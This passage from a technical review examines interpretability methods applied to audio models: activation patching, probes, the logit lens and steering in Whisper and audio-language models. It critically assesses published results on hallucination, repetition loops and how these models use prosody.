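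The researchers also trained a small network to guess which of the five layers a feature came from. It was right 50 percent of the time for the large model and 41 percent for the small one, which they interpret as a sign that the larger model's layers are more specialised. However, layer 2 supplied 62 percent of the large model's features and 40 percent of the small one's. Unless the researchers balanced the layers, which they don't mention, always guessing layer 2 would have been more accurate than the network for the large model and about as accurate for the small one.

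Finally, they tested whether the features could steer the large model. While it generated music from the prompt "Simple melody", they added one feature's direction to layer 24, 36 or 46, scaled to the strongest activation seen in that feature's examples. They then used CLAP to check whether the steered output was more similar to those examples than the unsteered output was.

This happened for 268 of 1,071 features, or 25 percent. The share ranged from 15 percent at layer 46 to 35 percent at layer 36, both with 100 active features. Singh and colleagues present these figures as evidence that some features are steerable. But random changes to the music should have moved about half of the results closer to the examples, so at full strength most directions evidently moved the music away from their own concept or damaged it.

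A listening test provides better evidence for the features that did work. Ten people each heard ten sets of clips, drawn from the 50 most steerable features, and chose which version best matched an example of the concept. Out of 100 choices, 66 were for the steered version, 17 for the unsteered version, and 17 for a version steered in a random direction by the same amount. Steering in some directions therefore changes the music in a recognizable way. The test can't show which depth is best for steering, because the researchers did not steer the early layers, where most of the features were.

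## How interventions are adapted to audio, with results from speech recognizers

To test whether a model uses the information that probes detect, researchers change its internal states while it runs. The standard techniques come from work on text and images, and some of their assumptions fail for speech. Speech recognizers make good test cases because their transcripts show which word has changed.

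### Activation patching and ablation

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain activation patching with a language model that completes sentences. The model first runs on "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter stores its internal states. It then runs on "The Colosseum is in". In a third run, the model gets the Colosseum sentence again, but the experimenter replaces one component's state with the one stored from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that component carries landmark information that the model uses. Repeating the third run for each component shows which ones affect the answer.

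A patch often moves the answer only part of the way. To measure this, let D be the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". The effect of a patch is

(D after patching − D for Colosseum) / (D for Eiffel Tower − D for Colosseum)

If D is 4 for the Eiffel Tower sentence, −4 for the Colosseum sentence and 0 after the patch, the effect is 0.5.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of copying also matters. Copying a state from the original run into the altered run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether the replaced state was necessary. The two tests can give different results. If two components both supply the landmark, restoring either one may bring back "Paris", but overwriting only one in the original run may change nothing.

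Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of replacing it with a meaningful alternative. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish zero ablation, which sets the state to zeros, from mean ablation, which sets it to its average over a dataset. They also describe a faster approximation to patching, known as attribution patching:

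estimated effect = gradient · (replacement state − original state)

The gradient shows how much the output measure changes when each number in the state changes slightly. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of patching each component, whereas actual patching needs a new run for each one. The estimate assumes that the output measure changes linearly with the state, so it becomes less reliable when patching changes the state a lot.

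The choice of replacement can change the conclusion. Zhang and Nanda looked for the layers that GPT-2 XL uses to recall facts, once by adding random noise to the subject of the sentence and once by swapping in a similar subject. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but with similar subjects the peak hardly stood out. They suspect that noise puts the model into states it doesn't normally enter, and recommend swapping in similar inputs instead. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that common interventions often push states outside their natural range. Some of these shifts are harmless because they don't affect the model's behaviour, but others activate normally dormant pathways, which can make a component look responsible for behaviour it doesn't ordinarily produce.

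### Patching a spectrogram classifier

Patching needs almost no change when a model takes sound as an image. Cirillo and colleagues took a vision transformer trained on photographs and fine-tuned it on spectrograms from ESC-50, a collection of 2,000 environmental recordings. It classified 88 percent of the test recordings correctly. They stored its internal states for a recording of a vacuum cleaner, then ran it on a recording of rain, replacing the output of one feed-forward module at a time with the stored output.

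Patching the module in any one of the first three blocks raised the score for "vacuum cleaner" enough to change the classification. In the first block, patching raised the score from 0.002 to 7.753. The recordings don't need to be aligned in time, because their spectrograms are the same size and one label covers each whole recording.

Cirillo and colleagues conclude that these early modules cause the vacuum cleaner prediction. That is correct for this pair of recordings, but it doesn't mean that the first block recognizes vacuum cleaners. States close to the input still contain much of the original sound, so replacing them across the whole spectrogram is almost the same as giving the model a different recording.

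### Why speech is harder

With text, an experimenter can choose two sentences that differ in one word and have the same number of tokens. Two spoken recordings rarely line up this way. If "pin" starts 80 milliseconds later in one recording than "bin" does in the other, every sound is off by four frames, about the length of an average phone, and a patch meant for the [b] lands on a different sound. This raises no error, because Whisper pads short recordings to 30 seconds, so every frame sequence has the same length.

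Speech also has no obvious neutral input. Silence isn't neutral for Whisper, which has a special output token for recordings without speech, and noise isn't neutral either. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) tested Whisper-large-v3 on the 8,732 clips of UrbanSound8K, a collection of city sounds. The model produced text for 99.97 percent of the clips, and for more than half of the clips the text was "so".

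Attention can spread a word's information over many frames, so patching one frame may have no effect. Patching all frames cannot locate the word in time, and it can also produce misleading results. In audio-language models, *Represented but Ignored* (2026) reports that patching the answer position consistently shifted the output in the expected direction, while patching all positions sometimes shifted it the opposite way.

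The logit lens multiplies an intermediate state by the matrix that normally converts the final state into a score for every token in the output vocabulary. Whisper's decoder has such a matrix, but its encoder only produces vectors that the decoder takes as input, so the logit lens can't be applied directly to the encoder.

### Probes on Whisper's encoder and decoder

In *Beyond Transcription* (2025; AAAI 2026), Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues adapted these techniques to Whisper-large-v3, which has 32 encoder layers and 32 decoder layers, and Qwen2-Audio, an audio-language model that combines the same encoder with a language model. Before intervening, they averaged the frames at each encoder layer and trained linear probes on the averages.

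| Property | Best encoder layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accent (four accents) | 22 | 97.0% |
| Speaker's gender | 25 | 94.6% |
| LibriSpeech "clean" or "other" recordings | 27 | 90.0% |
| Category of a spoken word (two at a time) | Last | 85.6% on average |

The gender probe scored only 55.5 percent at layer 0. This is surprising, because average pitch and timbre usually reveal a speaker's gender, and a probe on Gemma-4 12B identified it almost perfectly from the first layer. The low score may come from how the probe was set up rather than from missing information. Glazer and colleagues also asked Qwen2-Audio to state the speaker's gender, and it was right 87.8 percent of the time. They take the gap as evidence that the model encodes more information than it expresses. However, the probe had the advantage of training on 2,000 labelled examples.

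The accent result is less certain than it appears in the table. Glazer and colleagues report 97.0 percent accuracy at layer 22 in their main text, but their appendix lists 79.0 percent at layer 20 and 82.5 percent at layer 25. It would be odd for accuracy to rise that much over two layers and then drop. The appendix scores for each accent are all multiples of 2 percent, as they would be with 50 test recordings per accent, while the main text describes 337 test recordings in total. The two sets of scores may therefore come from different tests, and the peak at layer 22 needs confirmation.

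Glazer and colleagues synthesized 50 words in each of 11 categories, such as fruits, clothing and countries. Probes began to separate some categories in layers 18 to 21, which they interpret as the encoder understanding meaning. But the sound of a word also gives clues to its category, since many country names end in "-ia" or "-land" and many professions end in "-er". Countries were the easiest category, with an average score of 91.2 percent near the top of the encoder. A probe trained only on the words' phonemes would show how much of the score depends on sound.

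Translation provides better evidence that Whisper's encoder represents meaning. Shim, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2025), in *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically*, tested whether the vectors for a spoken sentence were closest to those for its spoken translation. They paired English, French and German with Chinese and Japanese, and removed sentences containing names or similar-sounding loanwords. Matching remained well above chance in the last encoder layers of Whisper-large-v2. When they compared two similar models, matching was weaker in the one without translation training. This is good evidence that the late encoder layers represent meaning, though how well they do so depends partly on the training task.

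Glazer and colleagues also probed the decoder at the token that ends a transcript. At layer 22, a probe separated error-free transcripts from very inaccurate ones with 93.4 percent accuracy, but other layers from 10 upward scored about 88 to 93 percent, so layer 22 doesn't stand out. Another probe separated speech from non-speech perfectly in layers 10 to 28, even though Whisper had transcribed the non-speech clips as words. By the last token, the decoder has already written its transcript, so this probe may only be distinguishing typical false transcripts, such as "thank you", from sentences in an audiobook. The result therefore doesn't establish that Whisper detects the absence of speech but doesn't act on it.

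### "White lice" and "white rice"

Recognizers sometimes write the word they would expect instead of the one they hear. To study this, Glazer and colleagues synthesized 700 sentences with an unlikely word, such as "white lice" in a context that suggests "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 of them, and Qwen2-Audio in 251. The researchers then blended the state of one component with its state for white noise:

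patched state = (1 − α) × original state + α × state for white noise

They applied this to components throughout the encoder and decoder and checked whether the spoken word reappeared.

| | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 153 | 251 |
| Corrected by some patch | 136 (88.9%) | 176 (70.1%) |
| Corrected by a patch in the encoder | 130 (85.0%) | 171 (68.1%) |
| Corrected by a patch in the decoder | 126 (82.4%) | 147 (58.6%) |

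Disrupting the encoder often made it easier for the model to recognize "lice", so Glazer and colleagues conclude that the bias towards expected words originates in the encoder. If the encoder handled sound and the decoder handled context, as many people assume, the disruption should have made "lice" harder to recognize.

In Whisper, patching one side corrected 130 errors, patching the other corrected 126, and 136 were corrected overall, so a patch on either side could correct 120 of them. If a successful patch showed where an error came from, most of these errors would have come from both sides, so the results don't support locating their source so precisely.

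The size of the search is a bigger problem. Whisper's encoder has 64 attention and feed-forward modules, and the method also allows patches on individual attention heads. Suppose that each module had only a 3 percent chance of tipping the choice back to "lice", independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the 64 would succeed is

1 − 0.97⁶⁴ ≈ 0.86

This is almost exactly the observed rate of 85 percent. The calculation shows that a high total can arise even if each module has only a weak effect, though it doesn't estimate the true chance rate, because real modules are not independent. Choosing a component on half of the errors and testing it on the other half would show whether that component has a strong effect.

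Glazer and colleagues patched only the sentences that Whisper had got wrong, which also makes success more likely. If the model gives "lice" and "rice" nearly equal probabilities, any disturbance can change its output, and in these sentences a change to the other word always counts as a correction. Patching the 547 sentences without this error would show how often the same disturbance turns "lice" into "rice".

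Even if the effect is reliable, it has two possible explanations. The encoder may combine the context with the ambiguous sound and shift its vectors towards "rice", or it may pass on the surrounding words, and the decoder then predicts "rice" from them. White noise in the encoder could weaken the bias in both cases, by removing the shift or by blurring the surrounding words. The experiment therefore shows that disturbing the encoder can correct such errors, but not that the bias towards "rice" arises there. Some studies of audio-language models use a matched recording instead of noise. Doing the same here, with a recording of "white rice", would make the result easier to interpret.

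### Repetition loops

Whisper can also get stuck repeating itself. In one case described by Glazer and colleagues, someone says "hey" ten times and Whisper writes it hundreds of times. The researchers collected 102 Japanese and English recordings prone to such loops. In each of the 32 decoder layers, they intervened on self-attention (over the transcript so far), cross-attention (over the encoder's frames), and the feed-forward network. They either zeroed a module's output or replaced it with its output on a clean recording without repetition.

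Patching cross-attention in layer 23 stopped the repetition in 76 percent of cases, and patching it in layer 18 resolved another 13 percent. Patching just one of the 20 cross-attention heads in layer 18 reduced repetition by 78.1 percent. Interventions on self-attention and the feed-forward networks had no measurable effect.

This finding is more convincing than the one about "white lice" because changing the other 64 modules didn't break the loops. If any disturbance could break a loop, some of those changes should have worked too. It is also plausible that cross-attention plays a role, since a decoder that loses its place in the recording may keep writing the same word. In one repetitive example, Glazer and colleagues found that the output of layer 18's cross-attention started large and then shrank, while the output of self-attention stayed large. They suggest that the loop starts when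 the decoder loses contact with the audio, and that self-attention then sustains it.

It is less clear that one head controls repetition. Patching layer 23 and patching the head in layer 18 each worked in most cases, so neither is the only place where patching can break a loop. Of the 102 recordings, 79 would be 77.5 percent and 80 would be 78.4 percent, so the 78.1 percent figure must describe a subset or a different measure. Glazer and colleagues say that engineers could adjust these components without harming normal performance, but they report no word error rates for the patched model.

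### Reading the encoder through the decoder

In Whisper's decoder, the logit lens works much as it does in a text model. Glazer and colleagues applied it to 100 recordings in each of six languages. The probability of the token Whisper finally wrote stayed low until about layer 20, then rose sharply, and the choice became stable around layer 25. The next token in the transcript entered the top ten candidates mainly from layer 29 on, compared with layer 21 in Qwen2-Audio. At layer 1 of Whisper, the lens gave the top token a probability of about 1, but this confidence disappeared a few layers later. Whisper is very unlikely to have determined the token that early, so the lens probably doesn't fit states at that depth, and early readings need caution.

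To inspect the encoder, researchers can use the whole decoder as the lens. They take the frames from an intermediate encoder layer, skip the remaining layers, apply the normalization that usually follows the last layer, and use the decoder to produce a transcript. *DecoderLens* (Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method and tested it on three sizes of Whisper. Glazer and colleagues later used the same procedure on larger models under the name "encoder lens".

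In the 24-layer encoder of Whisper-medium, Langedijk and colleagues got no text from the first seven layers. The next few layers produced unrelated words or long irrelevant sentences. In one example, layer 15 produced an almost correct transcript with "not news" instead of "not in use", and layer 21 corrected the mistake. Most recordings in nine languages followed a similar pattern.

The 32-layer encoder of Whisper-large-v3 produced readable text much later. Glazer and colleagues tested 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese and got mostly empty output up to layer 22. Between layers 20 and 27, the decoder sometimes wrote a fluent sentence that began correctly but then stopped matching the speech. When a speaker said "Yes, I need repose", layer 26 gave "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." From layer 27 to layer 30, many transcripts contained repetition loops, and only the last two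 layers gave correct transcripts.

Whisper-large-v3's decoder was trained on the output of the last encoder layer, so it may fail on an earlier layer because the format is different. Langedijk and colleagues call this representational drift. The lens results therefore don't establish that the encoder recognizes words only in its last two layers. Glazer and colleagues found some evidence of drift, because their probes could decode word categories from layers 18 to 21, where the lens still produced almost nothing.

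Given vectors from early encoder layers, Qwen2-Audio's decoder wrote "Kids are talking by the door" for 390 of the 400 recordings, whatever the language. Glazer and colleagues trace the sentence to a dataset of acted emotions that was probably in the training data. The decoder seems to produce memorized text when it can't interpret the vectors, since the early layers clearly don't contain this sentence.

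A correct transcript is much more informative than a failed one, because the decoder could hardly guess a long sentence without information from the encoder. Decoding from earlier layers also has a practical use. For seven languages that Whisper doesn't officially support, Shim and colleagues gave the decoder of Whisper-large-v2 the output of each encoder layer from 24 to 32, and chose the best layer on separate data. In five of the languages, a layer before the last gave fewer errors on both measures. For Javanese, layer 29 reduced the character error rate from 41.3 to 36.1 percent. Its transcripts had fewer Indonesian words than those from the last layer and stayed closer to the Javanese sounds.

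Training a small adapter to convert each layer's vectors into the final format would reduce the problem of unfamiliar input. But the adapter would be a kind of probe, so some of its success could come from its own training.

### Steering against hallucination

The main test case for steering speech recognizers has become hallucination, in which the model writes words for recordings without speech. The studies below all modified Whisper-large-v3 and tested it on UrbanSound8K, where the correct transcript is empty. The hallucination rate is the percentage of clips for which the model outputs any text. The last column gives the word error rate on clean LibriSpeech recordings. Each cell shows the rate before and after the change.

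| Method | Location | Hallucination rate | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off three head numbers | All decoder layers | 99.97 → 24.10 | 2.12 → 3.57 |
| Fine-tuning the same heads | All decoder layers | 99.97 → 15.51 | 2.12 → 2.19 |
| Adding one direction | Encoder layer 32 | 95.98 → 90.21 | 2.11 → 4.11 |
| Shifting 10 autoencoder features | Encoder layer 32 | 95.98 → 30.68 | 2.11 → 2.38 |
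| Shifting 10 autoencoder features | Encoder layers 26 and 32 | 95.98 → 19.88 | 2.11 → 3.70 |
| Removing four directions, always | Decoder layer 28 | 76.08 → 0.87 | 4.06 → 12.95 |
| Removing four directions, if speech is in doubt | Decoder layer 28 | 76.08 → 2.74 | 4.06 → 6.17 |

The starting rates differ because the studies define hallucination differently. Wang and colleagues count any text as a hallucination. The other studies first apply versions of Whisper's filter, which discards a transcript when the model assigns speech a low probability. A method can therefore lower the rate by making Whisper discard more transcripts, without improving the transcripts themselves.

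Wang and colleagues tested the decoder's self-attention heads by number. Switching off heads 1, 6 and 11 removed about three quarters of the hallucinations, which they attribute to "3 of the 20 heads". Each of the 32 layers has its own 20 heads, however, and they fine-tuned the heads with those three numbers in every layer, 96 heads in all. Head 1 in one layer has no special relation to head 1 in another, so the result doesn't show which layers cause hallucination. The heads' effects also aren't additive. Switching off heads 1 and 11 together worked less well than switching off head 1 alone, and adding head 0 to the original three raised both the hallucination rate and the word error rate.

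Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), who also developed AudioSAE, worked on the encoder instead. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, they trained linear classifiers to predict which non-speech clips would get past Whisper's filter. The classifiers improved towards the last encoder layers, and 50 to 100 autoencoder features were enough for nearly full accuracy. They then shifted the features that best predicted hallucination, each in proportion to its average activation. This worked much better than adding the average difference between the two groups of clips.

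The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the language. Shifting 10 features at layer 32 barely affected English, but the character error rate on one set of Chinese recordings rose from 9.3 to 42.9 percent. The autoencoder itself caused part of this increase. Replacing the encoder's states with their reconstructions, without any steering, gave an average error rate of 19.1 percent across the layers. Aparin and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder had seen no Chinese speech in training.

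The comparison of layers can't show where hallucination arises, because it used a steering strength tuned at the last layer for all layers, which favours the last layer. In Whisper-small, steering at layer 1 reduced the hallucination rate from 72.6 to 0.9 percent but raised the word error rate on clean speech to 124 percent. A model that can no longer recognize speech may also output no text when given noise, so a low hallucination rate is meaningful only alongside the error rate on speech.

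*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) subtracts the decoder states of correctly rejected non-speech clips from those of clips that caused hallucinations. It then removes the four main directions of these differences at decoder layer 28 while the model runs, using the same projection that Liu and colleagues applied to stored vectors. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala chose the layer using 1,200 clips from ESC-50 and a set of clean speech. The projection had little effect at early layers but reduced hallucinations substantially at middle and late ones. Removing the four directions also reduced hallucinations on two other sound collections, so the directions aren't specific to ESC-50.

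Removing the directions from every recording made Whisper reject 10.5 percent of clean speech recordings as non-speech, which probably explains most of the rise in word errors. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala therefore removed them only when Whisper's estimated probability of no speech was at least 5 percent, and false rejections fell to 2.9 percent. A system with a separate speech detector was nearly as effective against hallucination, with an average rate of 5.2 percent over three collections compared with 4.1 percent, and rejected no real speech. Its word error rate on clean recordings was also lower, at 2.7 percent compared with 6.2 percent.

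Aparin and colleagues argue from their results that hallucination is not only a decoder problem, since the encoder's states already differ between clips that cause it and clips that don't. The classifiers support this, although their labels come from Whisper's own scores. The success of steering adds little evidence, because the decoder gets all its information about the sound from the encoder's last layer. A large enough change there can alter the transcript even if the decoder alone determines whether to output words.

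## Interventions in audio-language models

Whisper's transcripts record a speaker's words but little about how the speaker said them. Researchers can ask an audio-language model whether someone sounds angry or is asking a question, then test whether the prosodic information that probes find inside the model affects its answer.

### From the recording to the answer

Most of these models have a projector between the audio encoder and the language model, usually a small network that converts the encoder's frames into vectors of the size the language model uses for words. The scores for the first word of the answer come from the last position in the language model's sequence, called the answer position.

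Suppose a speaker says "You're leaving?" with rising pitch, and the model answers that this is a statement. Three different failures could produce this same wrong answer. The encoder or projector may have lost the rise in pitch. The language model may have received it but failed to interpret it as a question. Or the language model's late layers may distinguish the recording from a statement while the final scores still favour the word "statement".

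*Represented but Ignored* tries to separate these cases in four models. Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio-Flamingo-3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio have encoders that follow Whisper's design, while Phi-4-multimodal has a Conformer encoder. Their language models have 28 or 32 layers.

The test recordings have the same words but different prosody. In CREMA-D and VESUS, actors speak the same sentences in happy, sad, angry and neutral voices. In IViE, 72 speakers read short sentences both as statements and as questions. Such pairs also suit activation patching, because if the speaker and the words stay the same, a patch that changes the answer must have transferred something about the prosody. *Tracing a Sparse Emotion-Control Circuit in LLM-Based Text-to-Speech* (2026) builds similar pairs for models that generate speech, keeping the text and speaker fixed and changing only the emotion reference.

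### Probes at each stage

The first probes used the output of the encoder and projector, averaged over time. In the three models with Whisper-style encoders, probes at the projector scored 69 to 92 percent on the four emotions and 71 to 81 percent on questions versus statements, well above the scores for untrained copies. In Phi-4-multimodal, a probe on a middle encoder layer identified 84 percent of the CREMA-D emotions, but a probe on the projector's output identified only 54 percent, fewer than in an untrained copy. The study concludes that this model loses much of the emotion information before the language model receives it.

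Another result from the same two researchers contradicts that conclusion. In *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) trained a linear probe on the answer position of Phi-4-multimodal. The probe correctly identified the emotion in 72 percent of CREMA-D recordings from speakers absent from its training data. The language model receives the recording only through the projector, so the emotion information must have passed through the projector. The earlier probe missed it, probably because of the averaging over time.

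*Represented but Ignored* applies the logit lens inside the language model, at the answer position. At each layer, it compares the scores of words such as "question" and "asking" with those of words such as "statement". It summarizes the comparison as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen question scores higher than a randomly chosen statement. Chance is 0.5, and the study counts a concept as decodable at 0.75 or above. Prosody was decodable in late layers in 8 of 11 combinations of model and recordings. The study excluded a twelfth combination, DeSTA2.5-Audio with CREMA-D, because the model had been trained on those recordings.

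To measure how much of this information reached the answers, the researchers gave each model the transcript alone, the recording, or the transcript with a note such as "(with anger)". They then calculated how far the recording closed the gap between the two transcript conditions:

share recovered = (recording − transcript) / (transcript with note − transcript)

On an additional emotion dataset, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 0.159 with the transcript, 0.371 with the recording and 0.970 with the note. The recording's score was 0.212 higher than the transcript's, which is 26 percent of the 0.811 difference between the transcript and the note. The table gives the corresponding percentages for the main recordings.

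| Recordings | Qwen2.5-Omni | Phi-4-multimodal | Audio-Flamingo-3 | DeSTA2.5-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IViE, question or statement | 36% | 31% | 30% | 0% |
| CREMA-D, four emotions | 48% | 23% (weakly decodable) | 92% | Excluded |
| VESUS, four emotions | 24% (weakly decodable) | 16% (weakly decodable) | 43% | 59% |

Of the eight combinations with decodable prosody, the study classifies seven as underuse. The exception is Audio-Flamingo-3 on CREMA-D, which did nearly as well with the recording as with the note. The most extreme case is DeSTA2.5-Audio on IViE. A linear probe perfectly separated its states for questions and statements, yet the model answered "statement" every time.

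An AUC can hide this kind of failure because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a model always scores "statement" five points too high, every question can still rank above every statement even though the model never answers "question". Some of the underuse may therefore come from a fixed preference for one answer word, even though the prosodic information reaches the output.

The evidence for question intonation is also weaker than it appears from the AUCs. In the three other models, the AUC was 0.81 to 0.83, but a linear probe extracted only 0.23 to 0.41 bits of information from the same states, out of the one bit that perfect separation would give.

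Even this amount may not all come from prosody. IViE contributes three sentence pairs, and one of them also differs in a word: "We live in Ealing." and "You live in Ealing?" The words alone identify the category for a third of the recordings, which provides 0.33 bits of information and could give an AUC as high as 0.78. The measured values are close to both. Repeating the analysis without the Ealing pair would show how much of the result depends on intonation. The emotion results don't have this problem, and neither does DeSTA2.5-Audio's perfect separation, which the words alone could not produce.

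### Changing the state at the answer position

The researchers next tested whether the late states influence the answer. They first used a form of steering, direction injection, which adds the difference between the average answer-position states of two categories:

h′ = h + α(average for angry − average for neutral)

Here h is the state at the layer where the logit lens worked best, and α sets the strength of the edit. The researchers split emotion into two contrasts, happy versus sad and neutral versus angry, which gave 18 combinations of model, dataset and contrast. In all 18, a larger α raised the score of the intended answer relative to the alternative.

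The answers themselves usually changed too. On CREMA-D's neutral and angry recordings, Qwen2.5-Omni recognized 37 percent of the angry ones without an edit, 76 percent at α = 1 and all of them at α = 2. However, a strong enough edit also made the model call some neutral recordings angry. The edit pushes the model towards one answer whatever the recording contains, so it doesn't restore the model's ability to tell the two emotions apart.

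Patching in the real answer-position state from the other recording in each pair had a similar effect. On VESUS, all 16 changes in the answers' log-odds went in the predicted direction, and patches in opposite directions had effects of similar size.

In two controls on Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-multimodal, patching the answer position at layer 1 had almost no effect, and patching every position at the late layer had a less orderly effect. In each cell of the table, the first number should be positive because the patch came from the question, happy or angry recording, and the second should be negative because the patch went in the opposite direction.

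| Model and contrast | Answer position only | All positions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, question/statement | +1.15 / −1.15 | +1.15 / −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, happy/sad | +3.23 / −3.17 | +1.12 / −1.52 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, angry/neutral | +3.37 / −3.38 | +3.23 / −1.20 |
| Phi-4-multimodal, question/statement | +1.69 / −1.80 | +3.19 / +1.65 |
| Phi-4-multimodal, happy/sad | +1.00 / −1.08 | −0.10 / −2.89 |
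| Phi-4-multimodal, angry/neutral | +0.54 / −0.47 | −0.37 / −0.46 |

The study presents both controls as evidence that the effect is specific to the answer position at the late layer. The layer-1 control is weak evidence. Both runs have the same text at the answer position, and after one layer that position has had little chance to take in information from the audio, so the patch replaces a state with a nearly identical one. A late-layer patch from another recording of the same category would better test whether swapping states has an effect of its own.

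The all-position result is probably due to misaligned positions. If two recordings filled the same number of positions, replacing every state would make the rest of the run identical to the other recording's run, and the model would give exactly that recording's scores. The irregular results suggest that the positions didn't match, as expected when a speaker takes longer to say one version of a sentence. They provide little evidence about where the model stores prosody.

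### Prosody, or the word the model is about to say?

The patches show that the late state influences the answer, but not what that state represents. The researchers chose the layer where the answer words were easiest to tell apart. For the sparse-autoencoder tests in Qwen2.5-Omni, this was layer 26 of 28. A direction at that layer could represent an angry voice or the word "angry", which the model is about to output. Adding either direction would raise the score for "angry".

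The researchers also trained sparse autoencoders on these states and found that 33 to 102 features accounted for 95 percent of the estimated influence on each answer. Some of the most influential emotion features correlated with loudness (0.51 to 0.73 for Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio-Flamingo-3 on CREMA-D). But a feature for the word "angry" would also correlate with loudness, because angry speech tends to be louder. The features for questions separated the two categories clearly but correlated with pitch slope at only about 0.3, a pattern that a feature for the answer word could also produce.

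Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, asked five models about a speaker's emotion, gender or language, or about an animal sound. They replaced the recording with silence, then restored the model's internal states from the original run one text position at a time. In every model, restoring the last position recovered the most probability for the correct answer. That position matters equally for animals and emotions, so here too it more likely holds the answer the model is forming than a representation of prosody.

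When Chen and colleagues restored all of a layer's text positions at once, the Qwen models showed almost no recovery until about layer 18, while Voxtral recovered much earlier. They infer that the Qwen models process sound and text separately until late in the network. But they patched only text positions, so the result shows at which layer information from the audio reaches the text. Earlier layers may already be processing the sound at the audio positions.

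A direction that represents prosody should still affect the model's responses when the answer words change. Researchers could compute the direction from questions answered with "angry" or "neutral", then test it on a prompt to reply to the speaker. If the model then responded as it would to an angry person, the direction would represent more than the word "angry".

### Information outside the answer scores

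Peng and Nuchged address part of this problem by separating the information in a model's final state that can affect its answer from the information that can't. A language model computes each answer's score as a weighted sum of the numbers in that state. If the state has two numbers, and the weights are (1, 0) for "angry" and (0, 0) for "neutral", only the first number affects the choice, so the second could record the speaker's emotion perfectly without changing the relative scores.

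When there are four possible emotions, only three directions in the final state affect their relative scores. The researchers used the same recordings to compare the model's answers with two probes, one trained on the four answer scores and one on the whole state. The first probe learns how best to choose between the existing scores, so its gain over the model's answers shows how much accuracy the model loses through a poor decision rule. Any further gain from the second probe shows how much emotion information lies outside the scores. The table gives accuracy on CREMA-D.

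| Model | Model's answers | Probe on the four scores | Probe on the whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 90.6% | 94.3% | 94.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 70.3% | 90.0% | 95.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 52.7% | 73.3% | 87.1% |
| Kimi-Audio | 39.9% | 58.5% | 85.7% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 27.9% | 35.4% | 72.2% |

Both losses appeared in all five models and on VESUS. Most of the shortfall came from the choice between scores in Qwen2-Audio and from information missing from the scores in Phi-4-multimodal. "Underuse" therefore covers at least two faults. A fixed preference for some answer words accounts for part of the fault in choosing between scores. Correcting each score for the model's average preference, without using correct labels, improved the answers in every case, by 1.0 to 13.9 percentage points.

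The researchers then tested whether the model uses emotion information that lies outside the answer scores. They swapped a small part of the late state between pairs of recordings with the same speaker and words but different emotions. Swapping four directions aligned with the answer scores changed the answer 1.8 to 36.3 percentage points more often than swapping four random directions. Swapping the four outside directions that best predicted emotion had an effect of at most 2.1 points.

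Near the output, part of this difference comes from how the researchers defined the directions. At the final state, the outside directions cannot alter the relative scores, even if they carry a lot of information about emotion. An earlier layer is a fairer test because later layers can still convert that information into a form that affects the output.

The researchers ran that test on Qwen2-Audio with CREMA-D. Swapping the outside directions had almost no effect at layer 16. The effect peaked at layer 20, where it matched that of the aligned directions, and then weakened towards the output. The effect of the aligned directions kept growing, until swapping them produced the other recording's emotion almost 50 percentage points more often than the random swap did. The swap at layer 20 shifted the output scores towards the other emotion by 0.19, but this was usually too little to change the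 answer.

This is the clearest sign so far that a middle layer contributes emotion information separate from the answer word. The evidence comes from one model and one dataset. The researchers chose the directions by how well they predicted emotion rather than how strongly they influenced the model, so other outside directions could have more influence.

### Decodable and used information in a vision model

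The experiments on prosody mostly test whether decodable information has any effect. Vision research shows that information can also have an effect without being decodable. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid. Each grid square is one position in the model, and an additional position collects information for the final answer.

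The researchers took an image with two shapes, A and B, and a copy without B. In the middle layers, they copied the model's state at A's position in the first image to the same position in the second. The second image already contained A, so the patch added no visible object, but the model's count changed from one to two. Probes could barely decode the total count from such states. In the last layers, probes decoded the count from the shapes' positions with over 90 percent accuracy, but patching those positions had no effect.

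The answer position showed a similar delay. Probes could read the count there by the middle layers, but only patches in the final layers changed the answer. Huang and Chang suggest that the model keeps writing new information into that position, which would overwrite an early patch.

In speech models too, a layer could influence the answer even if the logit lens doesn't decode an answer word from it. *Represented but Ignored* used the logit lens to choose where to intervene, so it would have missed such a layer. Patching each layer and each group of audio frames separately could reveal these layers, provided the recordings are aligned in time.

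### Text-like states between speech and speech

A language model that takes speech as input could convert it into something like text before processing its meaning. Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, looked for this conversion in models that take in and produce speech as discrete codes. The models' training sequences switch between speech and text within a sentence, so "the monkey climbed" might appear as text and the next few words as speech. The models never learn to transcribe a recording directly.

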